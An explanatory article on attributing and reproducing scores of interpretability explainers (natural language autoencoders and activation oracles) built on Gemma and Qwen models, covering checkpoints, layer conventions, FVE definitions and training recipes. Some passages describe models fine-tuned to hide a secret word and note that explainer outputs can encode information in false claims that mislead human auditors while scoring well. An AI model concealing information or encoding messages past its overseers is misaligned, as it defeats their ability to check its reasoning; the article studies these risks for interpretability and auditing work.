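# Attributing evaluation results to a checkpoint and layer, and making hosted results reproducible

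## Base models, checkpoints, layers and hosts

An evaluation score measures one trained model, run in one way on one set of test items. Papers, leaderboards and product pages often report the score under the name of the model's family instead. Attributing a result means identifying the exact model that produced it. Reproducing a result means obtaining that model again, running it under the same conditions and getting the same score within the expected noise. Both are hard for *explainers*, language models trained to turn the internal states of another language model into text, because several explainers can start from the same open model and share its name but learn different things from different parts of it. The explainers made for Google's Gemma-3-27B are a convenient example because their weights and documentation are public.

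### What "Gemma-3-27B" refers to

A language model is a calculation whose behaviour depends on its *weights*, in this case about 27 billion numbers. Google first set them by *pretraining*, in which an algorithm adjusted the weights until the model predicted the next token (a word or a piece of a word) well across a large body of text. *Fine-tuning* trains a finished model further on narrower material, producing a new set of weights in the same architecture. Google fine-tuned the pretrained Gemma to follow instructions and distributes both versions, with the suffix "pt" for pretrained and "it" for instruction-tuned. The metadata in Google's *Gemma 3 model card* (2025) list google/gemma-3-27b-pt as the base model of the instruction-tuned version.

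A model processes text through a stack of *layers*, also called blocks. Each token position has a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds its contribution to that vector. Interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and its value at one token position after one layer is an *activation*. The activation holds what the model has computed about the text up to that point, but nobody can read it directly.

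*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models in which a *verbalizer* turns an activation into text and a *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. The team works at Anthropic and built NLAs for its Claude models, but it also released pairs for open models through the Hugging Face account kitft. The model card for the larger Gemma verbalizer, *nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av*, lists google/gemma-3-27b-it as the starting point for fine-tuning and the residual stream output of block 41 as the source of the activations. According to the card, the verbalizer is no longer useful as a general-purpose language model.

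Others then copied the verbalizer. Neuronpedia's *nla-gemma3-27b-av-FP8*, from a platform for interpretability tools, is a version with most of the weights rounded to eight-bit numbers (quantization), which saves memory but can alter results. Its example launch command also loads the other two parts of the system at reduced precision, with the target model (the model whose activations the explainer describes) in eight bits and the reconstructor in four. The page gives its source as "kitft/nla-gemma3-27b-av", omitting the layer number, "L41", which is presumably still in a metadata file that Neuronpedia carried over unchanged. Featherless' *kitft/nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av* (2026), a commercial host's listing, keeps the original name in full and offers the model in eight-bit form.

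The eight-bit copy and the original appear to have different base models. Neuronpedia's page for the copy lists the pretrained google/gemma-3-27b-pt under "Base model", whereas kitft's card for the original names the instruction-tuned model. Both can be right, because Google's metadata list the pretrained model as the parent of the instruction-tuned one, and Neuronpedia's page probably shows the root of the family tree rather than the immediate parent. Users of the explainer need activations from the instruction-tuned model, which the verbalizer learned from. Someone who relied on the root alone would collect activations from the pretrained model, and might not notice the mistake because the explanations could still look sensible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their Claude NLAs appear to transfer to the pretrained model, though they did not study this carefully.

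Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, announced that the hosted service Neuronpedia offers gemma-3-27b-it through its API, together with an NLA source called "kitft-l41". They did not state the precision at which either runs. Neuronpedia's web page, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), shows only "Gemma 27B" and "Layer 41". The site also has a separate entry, *Gemma-3-27B*, for the model without the "it" suffix. AWS's *Gemma 3 27B PT* describes the pretrained model in its title but gives google.gemma-3-27b-it as the identifier to call.

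| Object | Derived from | Name in use |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Training from scratch on text | gemma-3-27b-pt |
| Instruction-tuned model | The pretrained model | gemma-3-27b-it |
| NLA verbalizer for layer 41 | The instruction-tuned model | nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av |
| Eight-bit copy | The verbalizer, with rounded weights | nla-gemma3-27b-av-FP8 |
| Hosted explainer | A verbalizer, a target model and serving software | "Gemma 27B, Layer 41"; kitft-l41 |

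"Gemma-3-27B" could loosely refer to any row of this table. From here on, the verbalizer's *base model* means gemma-3-27b-it, the model from which its fine-tuning started. The base model's name doesn't identify the explainer, because THU-KEG also fine-tuned *SAEVerbalizer-27B* from gemma-3-27b-it. THU-KEG trained that model to describe features found at layer 16 by a sparse autoencoder, another interpretability tool.

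A model is identified by its *checkpoint*, one saved set of weights, fixed by the contents of the files. Training software saves checkpoints at intervals, so a single run can leave dozens, and they may all share one name. ceselder, an independent developer, published the full set from one such run and reports in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* that the main quality score was 53 percent when the final stage of training began and settled at about 78 percent after 800 steps. A result that names only this repository could have come from a checkpoint at either end of that range.

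Layer numbers need a convention as well. *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, a small reproduction of the method by AlexWortega, defines "layer 18" as the output of block 18 and notes that the common software library stores it as entry 19 in its list of hidden states. The numbers differ because entry 0 holds the input embeddings, the token vectors that enter the first block. A user who picked entry 18 would get the output of block 17, and the code would run without an error because the vectors have the same length.

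### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains for a general audience that the method uses three models, which all start as copies of the same model. The target model stays frozen. Researchers run text through it, record activations at one chosen layer *l*, and rescale each activation to length one. The other two copies become the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

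The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with a special token where the vector should go. A language model normally looks up a stored embedding for each token, but here the software replaces the special token's embedding with the activation multiplied by a constant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the verbalizer sensitive to this constant and suggest a value near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer, well above the length of an ordinary token embedding. The verbalizer then writes an explanation token by token, sampling at temperature 1, which means drawing from its own unmodified probabilities, so two runs on the same activation will usually give different texts.

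The reconstructor receives only the explanation, wrapped in its own short prompt. It consists of the first *l* layers of the architecture, followed by a learned linear map with an offset that converts the activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. It is smaller than the verbalizer because it lacks the later layers. For Gemma, kitft's *NLA Models* lists 27 billion parameters for the verbalizer and 19 billion for the reconstructor.

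Training tries to make the guess match the original. Write *h* for an activation, *z* for an explanation that the verbalizer samples for it, and AR(*z*) for the reconstructor's output. The loss is the average squared distance between original and guess, over many activations and explanations:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the true activations from explanations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a string of sampled words and gradients can't pass back through the sampling. For each activation, it samples a group of explanations. Explanations with smaller reconstruction error receive higher rewards, and training makes the better ones in the group more likely. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point.

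A plain copy of the target model has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it produces nonsense when given one. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 write short analyses of text snippets, and fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce those analyses from the matching activations and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the analyses. The style of Claude's analyses, short paragraphs with headings, persists through the later training, so some of an NLA's output reflects whichever model wrote the texts for this fine-tuning.

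The loss doesn't require explanations to be true or even legible. In early experiments without the warm-up, some runs degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Finished NLAs also invent details. For example, given a couplet about a man and a carrot, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 produced a line about a white jacket that was not in the input. The researchers therefore read explanations for recurring themes and check them by other methods.

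### Fraction of variance explained

The usual score for an NLA compares its loss with the loss of a trivial strategy, which is to ignore the text and always guess the mean activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

This is the *fraction of variance explained*. It equals 1 when every reconstruction is perfect, 0 when the NLA does only as well as the mean, and less than 0 when it does worse.

As a small example, suppose that activations have two numbers instead of thousands and that the test set contains two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5). Each activation's squared distance from the mean is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the denominator of FVE is 0.5. If the reconstructor, working from the verbalizer's text, returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first activation and (0.6, 0.8) for the second, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.40, which average 0.24. Then FVE = 1 − 0.24/0.5 = 0.52,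 which means that the reconstructions from the text account for a little over half of the activations' variance around their mean.

Evaluations differ in the denominator they use for FVE. In *Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA*, ceselder uses the definition above and warns that a "mean-norm" baseline would give scores about 10 percentage points higher. "Mean-norm" most likely means that the mean is also rescaled to length one before the comparison. In the example, this moves the guess to about (0.71, 0.71) and raises the denominator to 0.586, which raises the FVE from 0.52 to 0.59 without any change to the explainer. ceselder's numbers fit this interpretation, since the published baseline of 0.627 would become roughly 0.78 and a score of 55 percent would become 64 percent.

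The test data matter too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised the score of an NLA on Gemma-3-27B from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors. On the released verbalizer's card, kitft reports 0.763, measured on the training set, an even mixture of chat transcripts and web text. The difference could come from a later checkpoint, different test activations or a different normalisation, but the two figures aren't enough to tell which. Both are plausible values for "the Gemma-3-27B NLA", so anyone checking a copy would need to know which to expect.

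### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained an older kind of explainer, a language model that receives a set of activations and answers a plain-English question, such as whether a review is positive. The prompt states which layer the activations came from and contains one placeholder token per activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software rescales each supplied activation to match the length of the oracle's own activation at the corresponding placeholder, then adds it there. An NLA verbalizer instead receives one activation and always the same request.

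Oracles and NLAs differ more in their training than in their input. An oracle has no reconstructor and learns from questions whose answers the researchers already know, because they know the text that produced the activations. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the system prompt (the standing instructions that a chat model receives), yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets, and a task of predicting the words just before or after the activations. The final stage of NLA training needs no labelled answers, only activations and a way to measure distance. An NLA is therefore not limited to the questions its makers thought to ask, but its training rewards only reconstruction.

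A single FVE would make no sense for an oracle, so researchers score it on whether its answers are right. The score therefore depends partly on how the question is worded. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of their secret-keeping tests and chose between them using a separate validation set. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings shifted the scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. They also suspect that an oracle can use the question to guess a plausible answer, whatever the activation contains.

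Oracles also show why the base model and the target model need separate names. One of the secret-keeping tests uses twenty variants of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle was made from the ordinary Gemma-2-9B-IT and trained only on that model's activations. It named the secret word from the variants' activations 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that also used the model's internals. The 21 percent is the result for that oracle's checkpoint on those twenty target models, with one prompt and activations from halfway through the layers. Calling it a result for Gemma-2-9B-IT would be misleading, even though the oracle and the target models were all made from that model.

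### Two problems

To interpret a score for "the Gemma-3-27B explainer", readers need to know which checkpoint was evaluated, which layer it was trained on, and which layer of which target model its input activations came from. Without these details, they can't tell whether two such scores differ because of the training recipe, the layer or the definition of FVE.

The other problem is whether evaluators can access that object again. Anyone can download and keep kitft's weights. But a score measured through a hosted service applies to the weights and software the operator was running that day, and the person who measured it usually has no copy of either.

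## How training makes explainers of the same base model differ

Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracle for Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's open model with about eight billion weights, in about ten hours on one H100 processor. Many people have access to that much computing time, and several have made explainers. The public explainers of Qwen3-8B and of the older Qwen2.5-7B show that naming the base model leaves much about an explainer unspecified.

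### Public explainers of two small models

The Qwen3-8B oracle is an *adapter*, a small add-on to the base model. Karvonen and colleagues made it by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W of the base model and trains only a correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W, and the rank r limits how complicated the correction can be. The team used r = 64 and α = 128. Of its million training examples, 600,000 trained the oracle to predict neighbouring words, 336,000 were yes-or-no questions and 64,000 concerned system prompts.

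ceselder's *nanonla-l24-av-qwen3-8b* explains activations of the same model at layer 24. It is the verbalizer of an NLA, but ceselder saved this copy after 1,000 steps of the supervised warm-up, before any reinforcement learning. It also takes in activations by addition, as the oracles do, and ceselder warns users not to substitute the replacement method of the original NLAs.

*NLA ordered-features* has the same base model and layer but a different objective. Its verbalizer lists about ten features of an activation. During reinforcement learning, the training code cuts the list off at a random point, which favours putting the most important features first. thejaminator's *qwen-hook-layer-9* is an adapter for describing sparse-autoencoder features. A second repository, thejaminator's *qwen-hook-layer-9-2ndsep*, has the same base model, layer and upload label, including the words "final model",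 so the label can't be used to tell whether the two hold the same weights.

The original NLA team released kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, a verbalizer for block 20 of Qwen2.5-7B with an FVE of 0.752 on its training data. As with Gemma, the starting point is the instruction-tuned model according to the card's text, but the pretrained one according to the page's family tree. anicka's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-universal-av* starts from the same instruction-tuned model, but a single adapter covers all 28 layers and the prompt includes the depth of each activation. anicka trained it on about 68,000 short descriptions from a filtered public corpus, and expects weaker results on harmful or sexual material. Its layer 20 score of 0.615 is a cosine similarity on held-out texts, so it can't be ranked against kitft's FVE of 0.752.

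| Explainer | Layers it learned from | Training | How the activation enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 25, 50 and 75 percent of depth | Supervised, on questions with known answers | Added after the second layer |
| ceselder, Qwen3-8B | 24 | Supervised warm-up only | Added after the second layer |
| kitft, Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | Warm-up, then reinforcement learning | Replaces a token embedding |
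| anicka, Qwen2.5-7B | All 28 | Supervised only; a separate version adds reinforcement learning | Replaces a token embedding, rescaled to length 150 |

### What the training data contributes

These explainers differ in too many ways to show which choice matters. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed one thing at a time. They trained a series of oracles from Qwen3-8B, each on exactly 50 million tokens at matched learning rates, with three random seeds when they had enough compute. They then scored every oracle on AObench, a set of eleven tests they built for the purpose.

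Some tests check whether an oracle can detect when the target model is about to abandon a line of reasoning, and others check whether the oracle invents details. Bauer and colleagues tried to rule out *text inversion*, in which an oracle recovers the nearby words from an activation and answers from those words alone, as any reader of the text could. One test supplies activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the answers change. The combined score is adjusted for chance, so guessing should score about 0.

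An oracle retrained with the baseline recipe of Karvonen and colleagues scored 0.244. It was trained on 50 million tokens, compared with 65 million for the oracle they published.

Replacing only the questions about system prompts raised the score to 0.310. Bauer and colleagues suspected that the old questions had taught the oracle to guess or answer vaguely, because many asked for details of a long prompt that a few activations might not contain. For the new dataset, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of thought, the reasoning that Qwen writes before an answer. Claude split it in two and wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from that part's activations.

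The second data change was to the text used for the word-prediction task. Karvonen and colleagues had taken some of it from the web, where the next words depend on a human author. Bauer and colleagues used *on-policy* data, text that Qwen had generated itself, because they expected Qwen's activations to hold more information about what Qwen will write. This change alone raised the score to 0.274. Bauer and colleagues admit that the comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the new conversational dataset also comes from Qwen's own reasoning and may already provide some of the same benefit.

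The full recipe reached 0.435. It combines both datasets with activations from five neighbouring layers and a stronger injection of the activation. The conversational data accounts for about a third of the total gain, more than any other step. Every oracle in the series has the same base model, so a result for "the Qwen3-8B activation oracle" could be 0.244 or 0.435 on the same benchmark.

Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the gains marginal in capability but substantial in ease of use. The oracles' specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Invented details became more frequent with the new conversational data, probably because a specific answer can be wrong in more ways than a vague one, then became rarer with the later changes. Language models scored many of these answers, and the researchers found the scoring noisy, so small differences between recipes deserve less weight than the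 broad ordering, which held across seeds.

Karvonen and colleagues had already tested the effect of data variety separately from quantity on Qwen3-8B. They compared two mixtures of 400,000 examples, one with the word-prediction task and one without it. The more varied mixture did better on most tests, even though it contained fewer direct questions and answers. Training on the full million examples gave still better results.

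The training data also affected how sensitive the oracles were to learning rate. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, oracles trained only on system-prompt questions inferred the user's gender from a secretive model with 91 percent accuracy at the best learning rate and 65 percent at the second best. Oracles trained on the full mixture were stable at all but the highest rate. A report that named the base model and dataset but not the learning rate would not have distinguished the two oracles trained only on system-prompt questions.

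The released checkpoints preserve the comparison, but users can load the wrong one by mistake. ceselder's *Ablation 2b* is an oracle from this series that differs from the baseline only in its layer. The sample code on its page loads the baseline adapter, with a comment telling the user to adjust the name. Someone who copied the code unchanged would evaluate the baseline oracle, which would work normally.

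### How the activation enters the explainer

Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the activation at each placeholder with the supplied one, as earlier work had done. During training, the placeholder activations then grew to 20 times their usual length by the time they reached the first layer's output, and to 100,000 times by the second. The team therefore switched to addition. For a placeholder activation *h* and a supplied activation *v*, the new value is

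h′ = h + s‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

with *s* = 1. This brings activations from different layers to a comparable scale.

When Bauer and colleagues doubled the strength *s*, the overall AObench score rose slightly and the score for avoiding hallucination rose more, from 79 to 85 percent. They also report that every Qwen3-8B run that replaced the embedding, as NLAs do, did significantly worse than addition, though they didn't test this formally. Their explanation is that activations point in quite different directions before and after the first layer, so a vector from the middle of the model fits in better once the first layers have run.

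Addition isn't always better. *Oracle Lens*, a family of explainers for the larger Qwen3.6-27B, includes versions that add the activation at layer 44 and versions that overwrite the one at layer 1. The best single-layer score, 0.188, comes from overwriting. With 30,000 training labels instead of 100,000, the same method scores 0.172. The developers recommend starting with an additive checkpoint rather than the best-scoring one, and they used the additive checkpoint for all their reported evaluations.

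The way an activation is inserted is part of the explainer, even though the weight files don't contain it. *Oracle Lens (AO)*, a related checkpoint on the same base model, takes its activation in place of the embedding of one particular marker token. Its developers warn that a wrong set-up "measures nothing". The explainer could still produce fluent text with a wrong set-up, but a low score would reflect an error in the evaluator's code.

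### The model that training starts from

Most explainers begin as copies of their target model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps by training several models to explain the same target. They proposed that a model has *privileged access* to its own workings, meaning that it can learn to explain them more accurately than another model given the same training.

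The first target model was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The explainers learned to describe features found by sparse autoencoders and were then tested on ordinary activations, a kind of input they hadn't seen in training. A second model used each description to predict where the described direction would be active in a set of texts. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100.

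| Explainer's starting model | Score on Llama-3.1-8B's activations |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with an aligned input map | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a random input map | 12.6 |

The much larger 70B model did worst, so general ability doesn't make up for a mismatch with the target. But the predecessor did as well as the target itself, which suggests that having similar activations matters more than being the same model. The two rows for the 70B model support this. Its activations have a different size from the target's, so Li and colleagues put a linear map in front of it. Training the map beforehand to line up the two models' activations almost tripled the score. Qwen3-8B also needed a map, but its map started out random, which may explain part of its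 deficit.

A different experiment avoids that problem. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, and the explainers had to predict whether and how its answer would change without the hint. They received only text, not activations, so they needed no map. An explainer made from Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for one made from Llama-3.1-8B and 8.9 percent for Qwen3-8B without the explainer training. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen probably retains much of the computation that produces Qwen's answers and can use it to predict them.

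The advantage is largest when data is scarce. With 0.8 percent of the training features, the Llama explainer of Llama-3.1-8B had reached 71 percent of its final score on held-out features, while the Qwen explainer had reached 35 percent of its lower final score. Two research groups could therefore find different gaps between the same pair of starting models because one used more training examples.

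### The texts used in the warm-up

An NLA's verbalizer also depends on the descriptions it imitates before reinforcement learning begins. To test how much, researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code. They asked Claude to write ordinary descriptions of text snippets for the first NLA, and descriptions in which every statement was false for the second. Claude still usually quoted the last words of a snippet correctly in the false descriptions, but most of the rest was made up. For example, its description of a notice for a textile workshop said the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages, which was false.

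After the warm-up, the ordinary NLA had an FVE of 0.61 and the second had 0.33. Reinforcement learning raised these to 0.70 and 0.68, but the explanations still differed. Claude Opus 4.8 checked their claims against 1,000 new texts and rated 99.3 percent of the second NLA's claims implausible. An evaluator who looked only at reconstruction would have considered the two NLAs almost equally good.

The ordinary NLA also made few plausible claims. The share fell from 21 percent after the warm-up to 7.6 percent at the end of training, while the NLA's reconstruction improved. "Plausible" here means true of the text, which is easier to check than whether a claim describes the model's computation.

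Two mechanisms could explain how explanations with false statements still allow good reconstruction. Much of the reconstruction may depend on the correct quotation of the last token, since an NLA warmed up only on the paragraph about that token still reached 0.67. False claims can also work as a code. If a verbalizer always described texts about dogs as recipes, the reconstructor could learn that "recipe" means dogs, and the explanation would mislead a human reader while still allowing good reconstruction.

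Reinforcement learning does remove some oddities introduced by the warm-up. When Claude ended every description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence vanished from the explanations within 100 iterations, presumably because it took up space without describing the activation. The result comes from one small model with 20,000 training documents. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 identified the theme of a text correctly far more often, 64 percent of the time, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. Reconstruction scores therefore can't rank NLAs by truthfulness, but the experiment doesn't show how badly a poor warm-up would affect a larger NLA.

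### What changes as training continues

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that explanations grow more informative over training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked several kinds of information separately and found that all of them increased at the start of training, but not all continued to increase.

Bazzani and Mossing trained twelve NLAs for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, using four recipes with three seeds each. One recipe copied the original method, and the others gave the verbalizer wider input, such as activations from many layers. Each run had a supervised warm-up and then 500 iterations of reinforcement learning, with 256 activations per iteration and eight sampled explanations per activation. They tested the verbalizers during training, using other language models to judge what the explanations revealed.

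All the scores rose steeply in the first 100 iterations. Afterwards they diverged.

| Test | What the explanations should reveal | After iteration 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | The secret word that a variant of Qwen3-8B hints at | Kept rising for most of training |
| Steering | A concept that researchers had added to the activations at layer 12 | Kept rising for most of training |
| MATH | A plausible technique behind an answer given without written working | Fell |
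| Historical period | Which of three periods between 1700 and 1920 a text comes from | Fell |
| Blog author age | Which of three age groups the author belongs to | No further gain |
| Hint influence | Whether a misleading mark caused a wrong answer | No further gain |

The reconstruction reward kept improving throughout training. The checkpoint with the best reconstruction would be better at finding secret words than the checkpoint from iteration 100, but worse at recognising mathematical methods.

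Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may lack the information needed for the two flat tests, where scores did not respond to longer training or to the improved recipes. The hint test requires predicting what Qwen would have done without the mark. In other work, activation-based methods, including NLAs, did not improve predictions of such counterfactual behaviour beyond what the transcript alone allowed. Age may be inherently hard to infer, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was also worse at inferring it than historical period or native language.

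Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the reward made some scores fall. Missing information can't be the cause, because the verbalizer was reporting that information at iteration 100. An explanation is limited to 150 tokens, and details that help an auditor may do little for reconstruction. Training could therefore replace a mention of the mathematical technique with a phrase that helps the reconstructor more.

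Such a phrase might be a quotation from the source text. In a side experiment, Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer the activations of twelve consecutive positions, and its longest word-for-word quotations averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. A reconstructor that saw only the last twelve tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for the whole NLA. Quotation can evidently earn much of the reward without telling a reader anything new. However, the quoting NLA did no worse than the baseline on most tests, so Bazzani and Mossing don't consider this a serious problem yet.

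The verbalizer may only need longer training or a better optimiser to score higher on secret words and added concepts. The reward seems to favour reporting them, and the scores rose through most of the run.

These explanations fit the curves, but no experiment in the paper separates them, and a decline could have several causes at once. Even without an explanation, it is useful in practice to know that the ranking of checkpoints from the same run depends on the test.

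Bazzani and Mossing also showed that a new objective can quickly change an existing explainer. They trained three finished verbalizers for 50 more iterations with an extra reward for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 graded each explanation from 1 to 9, and a grade *s* added β(*s* − 5)/4 to the reconstruction reward, with β chosen so that accuracy supplied about half of the variation. The share of true claims rose substantially, but sensitivity to added concepts fell. When they had rewarded accuracy from the start, the verbalizers avoided errors mainly by becoming vague.

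Explainers trained with the same recipe for the same number of steps can still differ because of the random seed. The seed determines, among other things, the order of the examples and which explanations the verbalizer samples, and small early differences can grow during training. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations expose facts that Qwen invented after a tool failed. The results varied so much between seeds that they declined to use this test to compare recipes. Researchers who trained only one NLA per recipe could have mistaken that variation for an effect of the recipe.

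### Which checkpoint is the final one

ceselder's release for Qwen3.6-27B makes the choice of checkpoint visible. It contains verbalizer adapters saved at steps 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 of reinforcement learning, along with reconstruction scores on held-out data for every tenth step up to 590.

More than half of the improvement came in the first ten steps, when FVE rose from 53.0 to 65.7 percent. It reached 72.6 percent at step 100, 75.6 at step 300 and 77.5 at step 590. The later gains are hardly larger than the fluctuations between neighbouring measurements, such as the rise from 76.2 percent at step 500 to 77.6 at step 510.

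ceselder doesn't know which checkpoint is most useful and guesses step 300. The sample code on the same page loads step 600, so a user who follows the code and one who follows the author's guess will evaluate different explainers from one repository. Judged by FVE the difference is about two percentage points. Bazzani and Mossing's results suggest that it could be larger, and in either direction, on a test of something else.

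Step numbers aren't comparable between projects either. ceselder lists 504 prompts per step, about twice the 256 activations in each of Bazzani and Mossing's iterations. Counted in activations, their iteration 100 corresponds to roughly step 51 of ceselder's run, well before the first saved adapter. If some abilities also peaked that early in Qwen3.6-27B, none of the released adapters would show them at their peak. This is only a possibility, because the models and training settings differ, and the remaining adapters can't be used to check it.

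The reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer, and ceselder scored each step with the reconstructor as it was at that step, but saved only the final version. Anyone who scores the step-300 adapter today must therefore pair it with a reconstructor that learned from later explanations, and can't expect to get exactly 75.6 percent. The adapters attach to ceselder's copy of Qwen3.6-27B, which already includes the warm-up and comes in a separate folder, not to the model that Alibaba released.

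Some developers put the training step in the repository name. The name of EvilScript's *Activation Oracle* for Gemma-4-31B-IT ends in "step-40000", so a reader can see when in training the developer saved it, but not why they chose that step.

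## How the choice of layer changes an explainer's score

Many explainers have a layer number in their names, such as the "L41" in kitft's Gemma verbalizer. The number usually refers to the layer whose activations the explainer learned from, but an evaluation can use activations from other layers. Two people can test the same checkpoint on the same texts and get different scores because they took activations from different layers of the target model.

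### Three layers in one evaluation

The *trained layer* is the one whose activations the explainer learned from. The *read layer* is the one whose activations it receives in a test. The *insertion layer* is the layer of the explainer's own network where the software inserts the activation. For the Qwen3-8B oracle from Karvonen and colleagues, the trained layers are at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the target model's depth, and the read layer in the main tests is at 50 percent. The insertion layer is the second of the oracle's 36 layers.

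The insertion layer also affects the score. Karvonen and colleagues compared insertion after the first and second layers. For the oracle made from Llama-3.3-70B, inserting after the second layer lowered training loss by about 10 percent, while inserting after the first lowered scores on the three evaluation tasks by 1 to 11 percent. Training loss did not differ significantly for Qwen3-8B or Gemma-2-9B, and they didn't compare evaluation scores on those models. Their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was set up differently. It was trained on activations from a single middle layer, and the software overwrites the activation after the oracle's first layer.

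A table column headed "Layer" could mean any of the three. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a method in which one language model explains the activations of several others. Its main results table lists layer 0 for the new method, 1 for activation oracles and 3 for an older technique. These are almost certainly insertion layers, because the new method supplies activations as extra token embeddings, before any layer of the explainer has run. A reader who took them for read layers would think the new method had explained activations from the start of the target model. In one of the paper's other experiments, the read layer is 27.

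### Why activations differ with depth

The residual stream is a running sum, so an activation can't contain anything that only later layers compute. After the first few layers, it mostly reflects the token and its close neighbours. By the middle layers, the model has combined information from more of the text. The last layers mainly help choose the next token, and their contributions can cancel or outweigh what earlier layers had represented clearly. A fact may therefore be easier to read from the middle layers than from the first or last ones.

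An explainer may score low at one read layer because the information is missing there, or because it never learned how that layer represents the information. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that both contribute to their oracles' poor results on early layers. Training a new explainer for each layer largely removes the second problem, but it requires much more training.

### Reading many layers with one oracle

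Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracles activations from several depths and asked classification questions, such as whether a headline is about China. The oracles performed about equally well at the three trained depths. They also performed well at depths of 33 and 66 percent, which the training data didn't include, but much worse at 0 and 10 percent.

Scores on all three secret-keeping tasks fell when the team moved the read layer from 50 to 75 percent, although the two layers had seemed interchangeable on classification. The oracles' training included classification but not secret-keeping, so the choice of layer may matter more on unfamiliar tasks.

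In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran a finer sweep of layers on four oracles, all trained with the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues. They used only the secret-word task and, at every layer of each target model, combined 20 secret words with five prompts, for 100 answers per layer.

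| Target model | Number of layers | Layers where the word is readable | Accuracy at the best trained layer | Accuracy at the best layer of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 9 to 32 | 47 percent | 50 percent, at layer 28 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | About 37 to 58 | 35 percent | 38 percent, at layer 51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | About 10 to 21 | 28 percent | 33 percent, at layer 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 31 to 59 | 53 percent | 56 percent, at layer 40 |

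The drop in the second half of Gemma-2-9B agrees with the earlier finding that 50 percent depth beats 75 percent, since two of the three secret-keeping tasks used that model. But on Qwen3.6-27B, 75 percent depth works better. The halfway layer is just short of the readable region, and there the oracle named the word only 6 percent of the time, while an oracle that ignored the activations could score 5 percent. At 75 percent depth, the oracle's accuracy was 35 percent in the sweep, or 41 percent according to the description of the set-up. An auditor who used the usual halfway layer would have concluded that this oracle doesn't work.

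### Training a new explainer for each layer

Bauer and colleagues tested several changes on AObench, including the choice of layer, and trained a new oracle for each layer choice. The oracle for layer 22 scored 0.025 higher than the one for layer 18. An oracle that received layers 21 to 25 scored higher still, with the largest improvement on tasks that compare a fine-tuned model with its original.

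The reported gain from using five layers is 0.05, but the chart's caption doesn't give the starting point. The extra layers add 0.025 to the score for layer 22 if the starting point is layer 18, and 0.05 if it is layer 22. Either way, the choice of layer changes the score much less than the whole recipe, which raised it by 0.191.

Using five layers also makes the oracle's input longer and its training slower. Bauer and colleagues therefore recommend a single layer at about 65 percent depth, which they say captures most of the gain, though the best depth may vary with the model and the application. The sweep on secret words supports their caution, because 65 percent depth in Gemma-2-9B is well above the layers where that oracle could read the word.

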